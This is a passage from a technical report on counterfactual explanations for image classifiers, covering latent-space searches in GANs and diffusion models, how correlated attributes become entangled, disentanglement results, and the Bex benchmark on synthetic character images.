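Three of the methods search the latent space of a GAN. Min-Edit, much like Latent-CF, looks for a code whose image receives the target label, with no penalty for distance from the original. C-Min-Edit adds that penalty. PIECE first finds values in the classifier's internal features that would be unusual in the target class, replaces them with more typical ones, and then looks for a code whose image produces the corrected features. A fourth method, alibi-CF, changes pixels directly, roughly as Wachter and colleagues proposed.

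| Method | MNIST: mean success over all targets | MNIST: images with at least one success | CIFAR-10: mean success over all targets | CIFAR-10: images with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | .62 | .98 | .98 | 1.00 |
| C-Min-Edit | .69 | .99 | .99 | 1.00 |
| PIECE | .27 | .79 | .75 | .99 |
| alibi-CF (pixels) | .61 | .77 | .92 | 1.00 |

On MNIST, Min-Edit found some counterfactual for nearly every digit but missed more than a third of the targets. Success depended heavily on the target. PIECE turned a four into a nine in 57% of attempts but a seven into a six in only 9%. Many searches ran out of time, but even excluding those, the success rate was well below 100%. Kareem and colleagues suspect that some settings restricted the search too much, since the loss sometimes kept rising, and that bugs in the original code caused other failures.

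The searches succeeded more often on CIFAR-10 photographs than on MNIST digits. This may be because the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much less accurate (58% to 84% in the versions used for the GAN methods, against 95% to 99% for MNIST), which could make their predictions easier to change. Kareem and colleagues warn against treating the higher success rates as a sign of better explanations, because the plausibility scores were considerably lower on CIFAR-10.

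The diffusion methods' results vary just as much from one dataset to another. In tests by Bender and colleagues, ACE flipped the classifier's prediction on 99% of ordinary smile images but only 3.4% of the artificial squares, while SCE flipped 81% of the smile images and 100% of the squares. A flip also doesn't guarantee a meaningful change. On smile images with a watermark, DiME flipped 88.5%, but only 12.4% of those flips also worked on a second network trained to imitate the classifier, so most of them were probably adversarial. Bender and colleagues calculate their other scores from successful flips alone, so ACE's scores on the squares describe about one image in thirty.

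## Why does a step in latent space change correlated attributes too?

Suppose that a latent search flips a smile classifier's label, and the new picture shows both a wider smile and a bolder watermark. The watermark may have changed for any of three reasons:

- The classifier uses the watermark. A bolder one raises the classifier's output, so the search makes it bolder.
- The generator ties the watermark to the smile. The two usually occurred together in its training photographs, so a latent step that widens the smile also makes the watermark bolder, even if the classifier ignores it.
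- The search exploits a local irregularity in the classifier, one of the small bumps that Bender and colleagues designed SCE to smooth out. A slight change in the watermark may cross the decision boundary at such a bump, although watermarks have no consistent effect on the output.

More than one of these can apply at once.

### An example with two attributes

A small invented example, which serves only as an illustration, shows how much of a change can come from the generator. Each image has a causal attribute $c$ (how much the person smiles) and a spurious attribute $s$ (how bold the watermark is). Both have mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. With $a=(c,s)^T$, the covariance matrix is

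$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier is linear. Its score is $w^Ta = w_c c + w_s s$, and a higher score means "smiling".

Many generators draw their latent codes from a distribution whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. To match this, the latent space in the example is the *whitened* attribute space. The encoder computes $z=\Sigma^{-1/2}a$, which removes the correlation, and the generator restores it with $a=\Sigma^{1/2}z$. The shortest latent step that raises the score by $d$ follows in three lines:

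1. In terms of the code, the score is $w^T\Sigma^{1/2}z = v^Tz$, where $v=\Sigma^{1/2}w$.
2. A step $\delta$ raises the score by $v^T\delta$, which is at most $\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). So the step must have a length of at least $d/\lVert v\rVert$, and the only step of that length points along $v$. It is $\delta = d\,v/\lVert v\rVert^2 = d\,\Sigma^{1/2}w/(w^T\Sigma w)$.
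3. The generator turns this step into a change of attributes:

$$\Delta a = \Sigma^{1/2}\delta = d\,\frac{\Sigma w}{w^T\Sigma w}$$

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) note in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* that whitening does not determine the rotation of the latent axes. Rotating the axes changes $\delta$ but not $\Delta a$, so choosing better axes in a whitened space cannot stop the step from changing correlated attributes.

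Now let $r=0.9$ and $d=1$. Classifier A uses only the smile, so $w=(1,0)$ and the attributes change by $(1, 0.9)$. Classifier B uses only the watermark, so $w=(0,1)$ and the attributes change by $(0.9, 1)$. The two explanations look almost alike, although the classifiers use different attributes.

The latent space places unusual combinations of attributes far from common ones. Widening the smile by 1 without changing the watermark takes a latent step of length $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}\approx 2.3$, compared with 1 for changing both together. A search that minimises latent distance therefore tends to change both.

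If the attributes follow a joint normal distribution, $\Delta a$ is the difference in average attributes between images with a given score and images that score $d$ higher. The explanation for classifier A shows how high-scoring images differ from low-scoring ones in the data, not what would happen if somebody intervened on one attribute.

Changing one attribute at a time shows which attribute each classifier uses. If we raise $s$ by 1, hold $c$ fixed, and query each classifier again, A's score stays the same and B's rises by 1. When $r=0$, the explanations are $(1,0)$ for A and $(0,1)$ for B, so they show this without the extra query.

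The table adds two more classifiers, C and D. Each pair of numbers gives the smile first and the watermark second.

| Classifier and its weights | Latent explanation if $r=0.9$ | Latent explanation if $r=0$ | Score change when only the smile rises by 1 | Score change when only the watermark rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B: (0, 1) | (0.9, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
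| C: (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: (1, −0.9) | (1, 0) | (0.55, −0.50) | 1 | −0.9 |

A correlation can also hide an attribute that the classifier uses. A bold watermark lowers classifier D's score almost as much as a smile raises it, but the latent explanation at $r=0.9$ widens the smile and leaves the watermark unchanged.

Negative weights of this kind can arise naturally. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a linear classifier with two features. One contains the signal plus noise, and the other contains only related noise, so the best classifier uses the second to cancel some of the noise in the first. The nearest counterfactual, computed directly on the features without a generator, always changes both. The paper warns that a user may wrongly conclude that the noise feature influences the decision. But the classifier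 gives that feature weight, so it is a used attribute, and the explanation is correct about the classifier. The user would instead be wrong to conclude that the feature is related to the true label.

### Real generators and single attributes

A similar formula holds for small steps in real generators, which are nonlinear. Let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, the matrix that lists how much each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. A gradient step in latent space changes the code by $\eta J^T\nabla f$, where $\nabla f$ is the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels and $\eta$ is the step size. The image then changes by roughly $\eta JJ^T\nabla f$, so $JJ^T$ takes the place of $\Sigma$ in the example. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves a general version for smoothly invertible generators. It shows that a latent gradient step matches a gradient step on the data manifold,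 with distances carried over from the latent space, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the step size.

In the example, multiplying by $\Sigma$ scales a joint increase in smile and watermark by 1.9 and a change in opposite directions by 0.1. A generator trained on images where one attribute rarely appears without the other should similarly tend to change them together.

This depends on measuring distance in the latent space, but distance can be measured in other ways. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) measures a latent step by how much it changes the decoded picture. Two latent spaces that generate the same distribution of pictures then give the same path. If the two-attribute search measured distance by the attributes themselves, classifier A's explanation would be $(1,0)$, as it should be. But the paper's method also penalizes entering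 regions where the autoencoder is uncertain, to keep the path near the training data. If the training set contained few smiling faces with a faint watermark, such a face may lie in one of these regions, and the correlation would still affect the path.

The single-attribute check needs a picture in which only the watermark has changed. According to *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), such a picture is hard to make because latent coordinates don't directly correspond to known attributes. Some methods don't try to change one attribute at a time. GANalyze, an early method, learns a latent direction that raises a classifier's output, and *Explaining in Style* criticises it for changing all the relevant attributes at once.

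A common approach uses labels to find a latent direction for each attribute. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) trains a linear classifier to separate the codes of CelebA faces that have an attribute from the codes of those that don't, and uses the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary as the direction for that attribute. Since smiling is highly correlated with several other attributes in CelebA, the researchers first balanced the data so that smiles were equally common in faces with and without each of those attributes. They also balanced the data by sex.

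*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) orthogonalises similar directions in StyleGAN2's latent space to produce grids of faces in which, for example, hair length varies along one side and skin tone along the other. In the two-attribute example, the smile and watermark directions are far from perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9). Subtracting the part of the smile direction that lies along the watermark direction leaves a direction that changes only the smile. Moving along this direction is the long route mentioned above, with a step of length 2.3.

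All of this requires somebody to have thought of the watermark and labelled it. A shortcut that nobody suspects has no direction to subtract.

### Bumps in the classifier's output

A search can change a spurious attribute even if the generator keeps the attributes separate and the classifier hardly uses the spurious one. As another example, let $r=0$ and let the score be $c+0.05\sin(40s)$, with the decision boundary at zero. The watermark can never move this score by more than 0.1, but where the sine term is steepest, the score rises twice as fast with the watermark as with the smile. For an image with $c=-0.04$ and $s=0$, raising the watermark by about 0.023 is enough to flip the label, while the smile would have to rise by 0.04, so the search will mostly change the watermark.

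A single-attribute check with the same tiny change would also flip the label and seem to confirm that the classifier relies on watermarks. The check is more reliable when it uses changes of several sizes on many images, because the ripple averages out while the effect of a real shortcut remains.

Averaging the slope over one full ripple (a watermark change of about 0.16) removes the ripple's effect and leaves the smile's. SCE's surrogate has a similar effect. Bender and colleagues test whether a flip also works on a second imitation of the classifier, which should catch flips that depend on such ripples. For a hair-colour classifier, 98% of SCE's counterfactuals passed, compared with 80% of ACE's, 64% of DiME's and 52% of FastDiME's. On artificial images of squares, removing the diffusion model from SCE reduced the pass rate from 96% to 41%, so smoothing doesn't replace the diffusion model.

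The comparison probably favours SCE, since SCE also searches on an imitation of the classifier. A counterfactual that passes may still contain changes from the generator. If the watermark became bolder along with the smile, both networks would change their predictions whether they used the smile or the watermark.

### Why disentanglement is not a full cure

If the generator ties attributes together, a latent space in which each coordinate controls one attribute would separate them, and DiVE's autoencoder is meant to learn one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone are not enough to find such a space, even when the true factors are independent. Two or more independent factors, whatever their distribution, can be recoded in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate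 depends on every factor while the overall distribution stays the same.

The simplest case has two independent factors that both follow a standard normal distribution. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves its shape unchanged, but each new axis mixes the two factors. A generator that reverses the rotation before drawing the image produces the same images as one that uses the true factors. Images alone therefore can't show which of the two generators a training method has learned.

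Choosing between latent representations that fit the data equally well requires labels or assumptions built into the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets to test how well the usual assumptions work. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

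Their theorem does not rule out that some assumptions suffice. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that two main conditions, along with some technical ones, identify the factors without labels, even if the factors are correlated:

- At every point, different factors change the image in perpendicular directions.
- Every combination of factor values can occur, even if some are rare.

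They illustrate the second condition with a ball on a rectangular field. Its position can be given by two distances along the sides or by an angle and a distance from some point. Only the first description allows every combination of values, because in the second the range of possible distances depends on the angle.

In experiments on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors, a penalty that enforced the first condition helped normalizing flows recover the factors, about equally well whether the factors were dependent or independent. Simon and colleagues also argue that ordinary variational autoencoders disentangle as well as they do because their encoders have a similar built-in tendency. When the researchers removed this tendency, the disentanglement score on Shapes3D, a set of rendered images of simple objects in a room, fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1.

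A mouth and a watermark in the corner come close to meeting the first condition because they occupy different pixels. A smile and the apparent age of the skin around it may not meet it. In Delzer and Bender's photographs, the watermark was usually but not always bold on smiling faces. If it had been bold on all of them and on no others, the second condition would have failed.

Correlated training data make entanglement worse in generators that draw their latent coordinates independently, as many do. Suppose one coordinate controlled only the smile and another only the watermark. Drawing them independently would produce many smiling faces with faint watermarks, which are rare in the training data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) proves that if the true factors are correlated and the latent coordinates are independent, a model can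 match the data perfectly only if it is entangled. Better training therefore doesn't solve the problem, and may make the model more entangled.

Träuble and colleagues then trained thousands of autoencoders on datasets in which they had correlated one pair of factors. In Shapes3D, they made larger objects go with larger viewing angles. Under a strong correlation, one latent coordinate typically changed size and angle together, and another changed them in opposite directions. These are the same two directions that $\Sigma$ stretches and shrinks in the two-attribute example. They also computed a score for how hard it is to separate two factors in the latent code:

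| Correlation between size and angle | Entanglement of size and angle | Median for uncorrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller on two other datasets. On dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, the strongest correlation gave 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the uncorrelated pairs.

One result is encouraging for the single-attribute check. A model trained on strongly correlated data could still reconstruct large objects seen from small angles, a combination absent from its training set. Its latent space had codes for these images, but changing any single coordinate didn't produce them. If photographs behave similarly, finding the latent code for a smiling face with a faint watermark would be harder than generating the image from that code.

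### Measuring causal disentanglement

*On Causally Disentangled Representations* (Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian, 2021) proposes two measures for data whose factors do not cause one another but may share a confounder. Computing either measure starts with identifying the latent coordinates $Z_I$ that belong to each factor $G_i$.

*Unconfoundedness* measures whether different factors use different coordinates:

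$$\mathrm{UC} = 1-\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{I,J}\frac{|Z_I\cap Z_J|}{|Z_I\cup Z_J|}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the number of pairs of factors, and the fraction is the share of coordinates that two factors have in common. If the smile uses coordinates 1 and 2 and the watermark uses 2 and 3, they share one coordinate out of three, so UC is 2/3. UC is 1 if no two factors share a coordinate and 0 if they all use the same ones.

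*Counterfactual generativeness* looks at the pictures instead. For each factor, it compares the effect of changing the factor's own coordinates with the effect of changing all the others:

$$\mathrm{CG} = \mathbb{E}_I\left|\,\mathrm{ACE}_{Z_I}-\mathrm{ACE}_{Z_{\setminus I}}\right|$$

To estimate the average causal effect (ACE), Reddy and colleagues replace the coordinates with very different values, generate a new picture, and measure the change in the probability a pretrained classifier assigns to the factor's original value. Suppose changing the smile's coordinates moves the probability of "smiling" by 0.8, and changing all the other coordinates moves it by 0.3. The smile then contributes the difference, 0.5, to the average, which would be 1 for a perfect model.

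Because of the absolute value, a model would also score 1 if the *other* coordinates had all the effect, so CG is only reliable if the coordinates were matched to the right factors at the start. The score also depends on the pretrained classifier. If it has learned the same spurious correlation, it may classify the smile as changed when only the watermark has changed.

Reddy and colleagues tested several autoencoders on CANDLE, their dataset of 12,546 rendered images of objects against realistic backgrounds. The dataset has built-in confounding; for example, very large objects don't appear indoors. UC ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 and CG from 0.19 to 0.28, even though some models had labels for 10% of the images.

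These scores have other possible explanations besides confounding. The autoencoders often failed to reproduce the small foreground objects at all, which lowers CG. The tests also assigned five or seven coordinates to each of six factors, so in a code with fewer than thirty coordinates, some factors had to share coordinates.

The two measures can disagree. On dSprites, which has no confounding, one autoencoder reached a UC of 0.90 but a CG of 0.04. Its factors mostly used separate coordinates, but changing a factor's own coordinates affected that factor barely more than changing the other coordinates did. CG is more relevant to counterfactual explanations because it tests the pictures that a user would see.

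### Disentangling attributes that are correlated

Much of the later work gives up the demand that latent coordinates be independent. Łazęcka and Szczurek show what this demand costs even when labels for the attributes are available. Their formulas give three versions of the code in the two-attribute example with $r=0.9$:

| Requirement on the two coordinates | Correlation with own attribute | Correlation with the other attribute |
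|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated with each other | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Uncorrelated with the other attribute | 0.44 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.9 |

They prove that a coordinate always matches its attribute best with no correlation requirement, less well if the coordinates must be uncorrelated with each other, and worst if each must be uncorrelated with the other attribute. Without either requirement, the coordinates are the smile and the watermark themselves. The shortest latent step for classifier A then changes only the smile, so this search needs correlated coordinates.

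Some counterfactual methods still enforce independence. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) does this for models that predict a number, such as the angle of a rotated digit. The method trains an encoder against an adversary that is trained to recover the prediction from the code, so the encoder learns to remove information that helps predict it. The generator then receives this code and the desired prediction. In the paper's example, a digit turns by 45 degrees and keeps its handwriting style.

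This works if style and angle are unrelated, but the original problem returns when attributes are correlated. For classifier A, the code may contain only the part of the watermark that the smile doesn't predict, which is $s-0.9c$. If the desired smile rises by 1 and this code stays the same, the watermark rises by 0.9, so the explanation is again $(1, 0.9)$, as in the whitened latent space. LeapFactual, the flow-matching method of Cao and colleagues, has the same problem.

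Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, replace independence with *conditional* independence. Among images with the same degree of smile, the smile's part of the code should reveal nothing about the watermark's part, and likewise for images with the same watermark. This allows for the correlation in the data and removes only the additional mixing. They compared the options on a linear problem with two noisy attributes, training with a correlation of 0.8 and testing with none:

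| Training objective | Variance explained in training | Variance explained in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the attributes | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Predict them from independent codes | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Predict them from conditionally independent codes | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Only the conditional version recovered the true relation between attributes and data. But the test measured prediction, so it is only indirect evidence that the conditional version produces better counterfactual images.

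The conditional version also depends on how finely the labels describe the data. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) studies correlations hidden within a single label. In data from motion sensors, "walking" may include strolls and brisk walks, and one user may hardly ever walk briskly. Conditioning on "walking" doesn't account for this, and the code loses information about the type of walk. The paper's method alternates between disentangling the code and searching it for such subgroups. Its accuracy on seven datasets was an average of 7.8% higher than the best competitor's. A smile classifier could have the same problem if broad grins and slight smiles were both labeled "smiling" but the watermark were bold only on the grins.

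Other methods need no labels and assume only that every combination of attributes is possible, much like Simon and colleagues' second condition. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass but could stand on sand. They penalise a code if some combinations of its values lie far from every training image's code, regardless of how common those combinations are. This improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61% over earlier methods. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that mixing parts of different images' codes still yields valid images. Its disentanglement score on Shapes3D fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 when up to three pairs of factors were correlated. Both results come from benchmarks with known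 factors, whose images are much simpler than photographs of faces.

A little supervision may be more practical. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to convert the two mixed coordinates in their entangled Shapes3D models into size and angle. The entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 under the strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under the medium one. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor worked even better and often gave perfect disentanglement. Such pairs are easy to make for a watermark, by pasting a bold or a faint one onto the same photograph, but it is harder to photograph the same person twice with only the apparent age or sex changed.

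## What do tests on synthetic images show?

When a search meant to add a smile also makes the watermark bolder, the cause may be the classifier, the generator or a small irregularity in the classifier's output. The cause is hard to identify in photographs because nobody has a complete list of what they contain. Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) object in *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that CelebA's labels don't fully describe its faces and that some, such as "attractive", are subjective. CelebA has no label for lighting, for example, so a test that relies on its labels will miss an explanation that changes the lighting.

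Synthetic images avoid this problem. A program draws each image from a short list of attributes, so a researcher can tell which ones an explanation changed. The researcher also decides which attribute determines the label and how strongly another attribute correlates with it. Changing one attribute and redrawing the image shows whether the classifier uses that attribute.

### The Bex benchmark

Velazquez and colleagues built Bex, a benchmark that compares six explainers on images of single characters. *Towards Robustness in Computer-based Image Understanding*, the first author's doctoral thesis (Velázquez Dorta, 2023), gives the details. The images come from Synbols, a program that draws characters in many fonts. Seven attributes describe each image completely: the character and font (48 options each), the background colour (two options), the horizontal position, the vertical position, the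 rotation and the size.

The characters are numbered, and the label depends on whether the number is odd or even, so the character is the causal attribute and the font is the spurious one. The four datasets differ in how many fonts are correlated with the label (6 or 10) and how strongly (0.5 or 0.95). The other fonts are unrelated to the label. The researchers also added 5% noise to the character, which gives a classifier some reason to use the font as well.

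Every explainer in Bex uses the same generator, a network trained to draw a Synbols image from its attributes. The explainers search those attributes directly, so the latent space is disentangled. Bex runs DiVE without its own autoencoder and uses only AttFind, StylEx's procedure for choosing which coordinates to change. No explainer can score higher by having a better generator, but this means Bex tests only the search. If an explanation changes the font, entanglement is unlikely to be the reason.

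The report has already described four of the explainers: xGEM, Latent-CF, DiVE and StylEx. DiCE minimises much the same loss as xGEM, plus a term that pushes apart the counterfactuals for the same image. Growing Spheres searches without gradients. It finds the smallest sphere around the original code that contains a differently classified point, moves to that point, and then undoes the smallest changes.

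For comparison, Velazquez and colleagues added a search that is given the spurious attribute and changes only that one. They call it an oracle, but "informed search" is a clearer name because it is a search method, not a classifier that judges the results.

### How Bex scores an explainer

Bex compares two labels for each changed image: the classifier's label and the correct one, which follows from the character. There are four possible outcomes:

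| | Correct label stays the same | Correct label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier's label stays the same** | Nothing found | "Causal flip": a success |
| **Classifier's label changes** | "Non-causal flip": a success | "Trivial": discarded |

An explanation is a success if exactly one of the two labels changes and the change is small enough. In symbols, the successes for a code $z$ are

$$\mathrm{SCE}(z)=\{z' : \lVert z'-z\rVert_1\le r\ \text{ and }\ [\hat h(z')\ne\hat h(z)]\oplus[h_c(z')\ne h_c(z)]\}$$

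where $\hat h$ is the classifier, $h_c$ is the rule that gives the correct label, $r$ is the largest permitted change, and $\oplus$ means that one condition holds but not both.

In a "causal flip", the causal attribute changes but the classifier's label does not. The name is misleading because the label doesn't flip, so the image is not a counterfactual explanation in the usual sense. Velázquez Dorta gives the example of removing the dog from a photograph without changing the output of a dog classifier. A non-causal flip would be a new background that stops the classifier from detecting a dog that is still there.

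An explainer could collect many successes by repeating one useful change with random variations, so Bex removes the repeats:

1. Sort the successes by the size of the change, and keep the smallest.
2. Go through the others in order. Keep each one whose direction is roughly perpendicular or opposite to the directions already kept.
3. Count the successes that remain.

The explainer's score is this count averaged over images. Opposite directions count separately because a user learns something different from each. For example, if both darker and lighter hair change a gender classifier's output, they count as two findings.

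Suppose that four successes for one image change its size and rotation by $(0.2, 0)$, $(-0.3, 0)$, $(0.4, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. The first is kept because it is the smallest, the second because it is opposite to the first, and the fourth because it is perpendicular to both. The third is dropped because it has the same direction as the first, so the score is 3. But the pseudocode in the thesis is looser than the description and accepts any change that is opposite to at least one already kept. It would therefore also keep $(0.4, 0)$, which is opposite to $(-0.3, 0)$, and return 4.

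### The explainers find about one explanation each

| Explainer | 6 fonts, correlation 0.5 | 6 fonts, correlation 0.95 | 10 fonts, correlation 0.5 | 10 fonts, correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed search | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 3.63 |
| DiCE | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| xGEM | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| StylEx | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| DiVE | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
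| Latent-CF | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

DiCE and xGEM score highest of the six explainers, but the informed search scores two to three times as high as the best of them. The differences among the explainers are small by comparison. A method could score higher than the informed search, which never changes the character and so can't find any causal flips.

DiCE differs from xGEM mainly in its diversity term, which penalizes similar counterfactuals. On these images, the term hardly increased the number of distinct findings, and the two methods scored almost the same.

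Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 roughly doubled the classifier's reliance on the font but barely changed the explainers' scores. The informed search changes only the font, so the rate at which it flips the classifier's label measures this reliance. The rate rose from 41% to 77% with 6 spurious fonts, and from 35% to 71% with 10. The largest change in an explainer's score was StylEx's increase from 1.04 to 1.17. Velázquez Dorta found the same pattern in further runs with correlations from 0.1 to 0.95 and with 4 to 10 spurious fonts.

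A score near 1 can mean quite different things, depending on which attributes the explainer changed:

- DiVE changed almost nothing but the font, especially when the correlation was strong. It found the shortcut, but not several distinct ways of exploiting it. Its flip rate also rose with the correlation, from 25% to 37% with 6 fonts.
- StylEx and Growing Spheres concentrated on one or two attributes and often changed the character.
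- DiCE, xGEM and Latent-CF, which follow the classifier's gradient, changed nearly all the attributes.

DiVE blocks influential dimensions, which could have hidden the shortcut. That did not happen here, presumably because the character was influential enough for DiVE to block it. A classifier that used only the font would be a harder test.

The Latent-CF results show a weakness in Bex's score. According to Velázquez Dorta, Latent-CF changed every attribute slightly and produced images that resemble adversarial attacks. Bex still counts these as non-causal flips, because the classifier's label changed and the character did not. The score limits how large a change can be but not how small, so a counterfactual that exploits a small irregularity in the classifier's output can score as high as one that reveals a real shortcut.

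The methods would rank differently if judged only by how often they flipped the classifier's label. At a correlation of 0.5, xGEM flipped the label far more often than the informed search did (71% against 41% with 6 fonts), but most of xGEM's explanations were redundant.

The thesis also reports success rates, but these are inconsistent with the flip rates. With 6 fonts and a correlation of 0.5, DiVE's flip rate was 25% and its success rate was 67.5%, and 93% of the successes were non-causal flips. If these percentages refer to the same set of explanations, about 63% of explanations were non-causal flips, which is impossible when only 25% were flips of any kind.

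### When the correct label is unclear

Causal flips made up 26% to 29% of DiCE's successes and 17% to 22% of StylEx's, but less than 7% of DiVE's and xGEM's. Growing Spheres and Latent-CF produced none. Some of these flips usefully reveal characters that the classifier can't recognise. Others come from images of characters that don't exist. The explainers sometimes merged two letters or put an accent on a consonant, and it is unclear whether such a symbol should count as odd or even.

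Velázquez Dorta proves a related limit: knowing every attribute doesn't guarantee that a perfect image classifier exists. If two different lists of attributes produce exactly the same image but have different correct labels, a classifier that receives only the image and gives it one label will be wrong for at least one of the lists. Its accuracy would be zero on a dataset made up entirely of images generated from that list. Some disagreements between a classifier and the correct label are therefore unavoidable.

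### Explaining letters that the generator has never seen

Rodríguez and colleagues had already tested DiVE on Synbols, in an experiment that complements Bex because DiVE had to learn its own latent space. They used 100,000 black-and-white images, 32 pixels wide and high, of 48 Latin characters in more than a thousand fonts. They trained the autoencoder on 32 of the characters and used DiVE to explain a classifier of the other 16.

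Rodríguez and colleagues gave each of those 16 characters its own set of fonts, as described in their supplement. They trained a network to recognise fonts, used its internal features to sort the fonts by appearance into 16 groups, and assigned one group to each character. For example, "h" appeared in heavy poster fonts and "ô" in flowing scripts. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise a letter by the style of its strokes instead of its shape.

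An explanation succeeded if the classifier and an oracle gave the changed image different labels. In one example, the classifier labelled a changed "h" as "w", but the oracle did not. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the success rate against how similar the original and changed images were, measured with the oracle's internal features. Every version of DiVE did better on both measures than xGEM+, which is xGEM with DiVE's autoencoder architecture. The versions that block or group dimensions according to their influence did best. The results were similar when the autoencoder was trained on the same characters as the classifier.

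This suggests that a generator can help expose a shortcut without having learned the correlation behind it. The autoencoder's training images contained no "h", so it could not have learned to associate "h" with heavy strokes. If it had been trained on the classifier's images, it might have changed letter and font together, as the generators in the previous section did with correlated attributes.

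However, the test does not show which attribute changed. Two classifiers could disagree because of the font, a slight distortion of the letter or an adversarial change. An adversarial example would do very well on both measures, since it stays close to the original and fools only the classifier. The autoencoder makes adversarial changes less likely but does not rule them out. Bex could have settled this by listing the changed attributes, but it does not use the learned latent space.

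### A square on a plain background

Bender and colleagues used even simpler images to test SCE, their diffusion-based explainer. Four factors determine each image, including the brightness of a square and of the background. The square's brightness is the causal attribute. In the training data it is correlated with the background's brightness, which is more conspicuous, and the classifier learns to use the background.

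A correct explanation of this classifier should therefore change the background. If changing only the square flipped the label, the result would be a true counterfactual, but it would not reveal the classifier's main fault. Users learn the most from seeing both changes separately, and SCE's lock is meant to produce both.

The lock seems to work, since SCE's counterfactuals for these images were far less diverse without it. In Bex, DiCE's diversity term made almost no difference. A strict ban on repeating a change, like SCE's lock, may work better than a penalty like DiCE's. But the two tests used different images and measures, and a high diversity score doesn't prove that one counterfactual changed the square and the other the background.

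ACE's results show that an explainer's failure on a simple dataset can be specific to that dataset. ACE rarely flipped a label on the squares but nearly always did so on ordinary smile photographs. A classifier may provide almost no gradient to follow on a plain image, which would explain both ACE's failures on the squares and why SCE needed its smoothed surrogate there. Velázquez Dorta argues that an explainer that can't find useful and diverse explanations on a simple synthetic dataset is very unlikely to find them on real ones. ACE's results don't refute this argument, because flipping a label is much easier than finding a useful and diverse set of explanations.

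### The same flip can count as a success or a failure

Rodríguez and colleagues call an explanation valuable if it changes the classifier's label, stays close to the original image and doesn't change the main attribute. For a smile classifier, a change of skin colour that changed the label would be valuable because it exposes a bias. Such explanations are false counterfactuals in this report's terms, and a reader who wants explanations to change the causal attribute would consider them failures.

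If both standards use the same oracle, they rank explainers in opposite orders. Among counterfactuals that flip the classifier's label, DiVE's standard counts those that leave the oracle's label unchanged as successes, and the causal standard counts the rest. Suppose that explainer X changes only the font in 90 out of 100 flips and the character in the other 10, while explainer Y does the reverse. X then has a success rate of 90% by DiVE's standard and 10% by the causal standard, and Y's rates are swapped. A statement that one explainer "outperforms" another therefore means little without the standard.

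Bex uses DiVE's standard but applies it differently. It discards trivial explanations without penalizing them, so an explainer can produce many and still score well. DiCE and xGEM had the highest scores and also the highest shares of trivial explanations, between 6% and 12%. Latent-CF had the lowest score and no trivial explanations. A reader who prefers causal changes would therefore also rank DiCE and xGEM highest and Latent-CF lowest, but on the basis of the trivial explanations that Bex discards.

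Scores on both standards depend on the classifier as well as the explainer, because the right answer depends on what the classifier uses. If a classifier ignores fonts, a faithful explainer will change only characters and score zero by DiVE's standard. The same explainer would score zero by the causal standard on a classifier that uses only fonts. Bex partly solves this with the informed search, which shows that there were font changes to find. DiVE's test has no such reference, so its success rates can be used to compare explainers on one classifier but not to judge a single explainer.

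Non-causal flips are useful as evidence because they leave the character unchanged, so something else, either a shortcut or a bump, must have changed the classifier's label. If the character and font both change, as the smile and watermark did in earlier examples, the image doesn't show which change mattered. A trivial explanation can therefore hide a shortcut, and a benchmark that rewards changes to the causal attribute would give it the highest score unless it also checked that the font had stayed the same.

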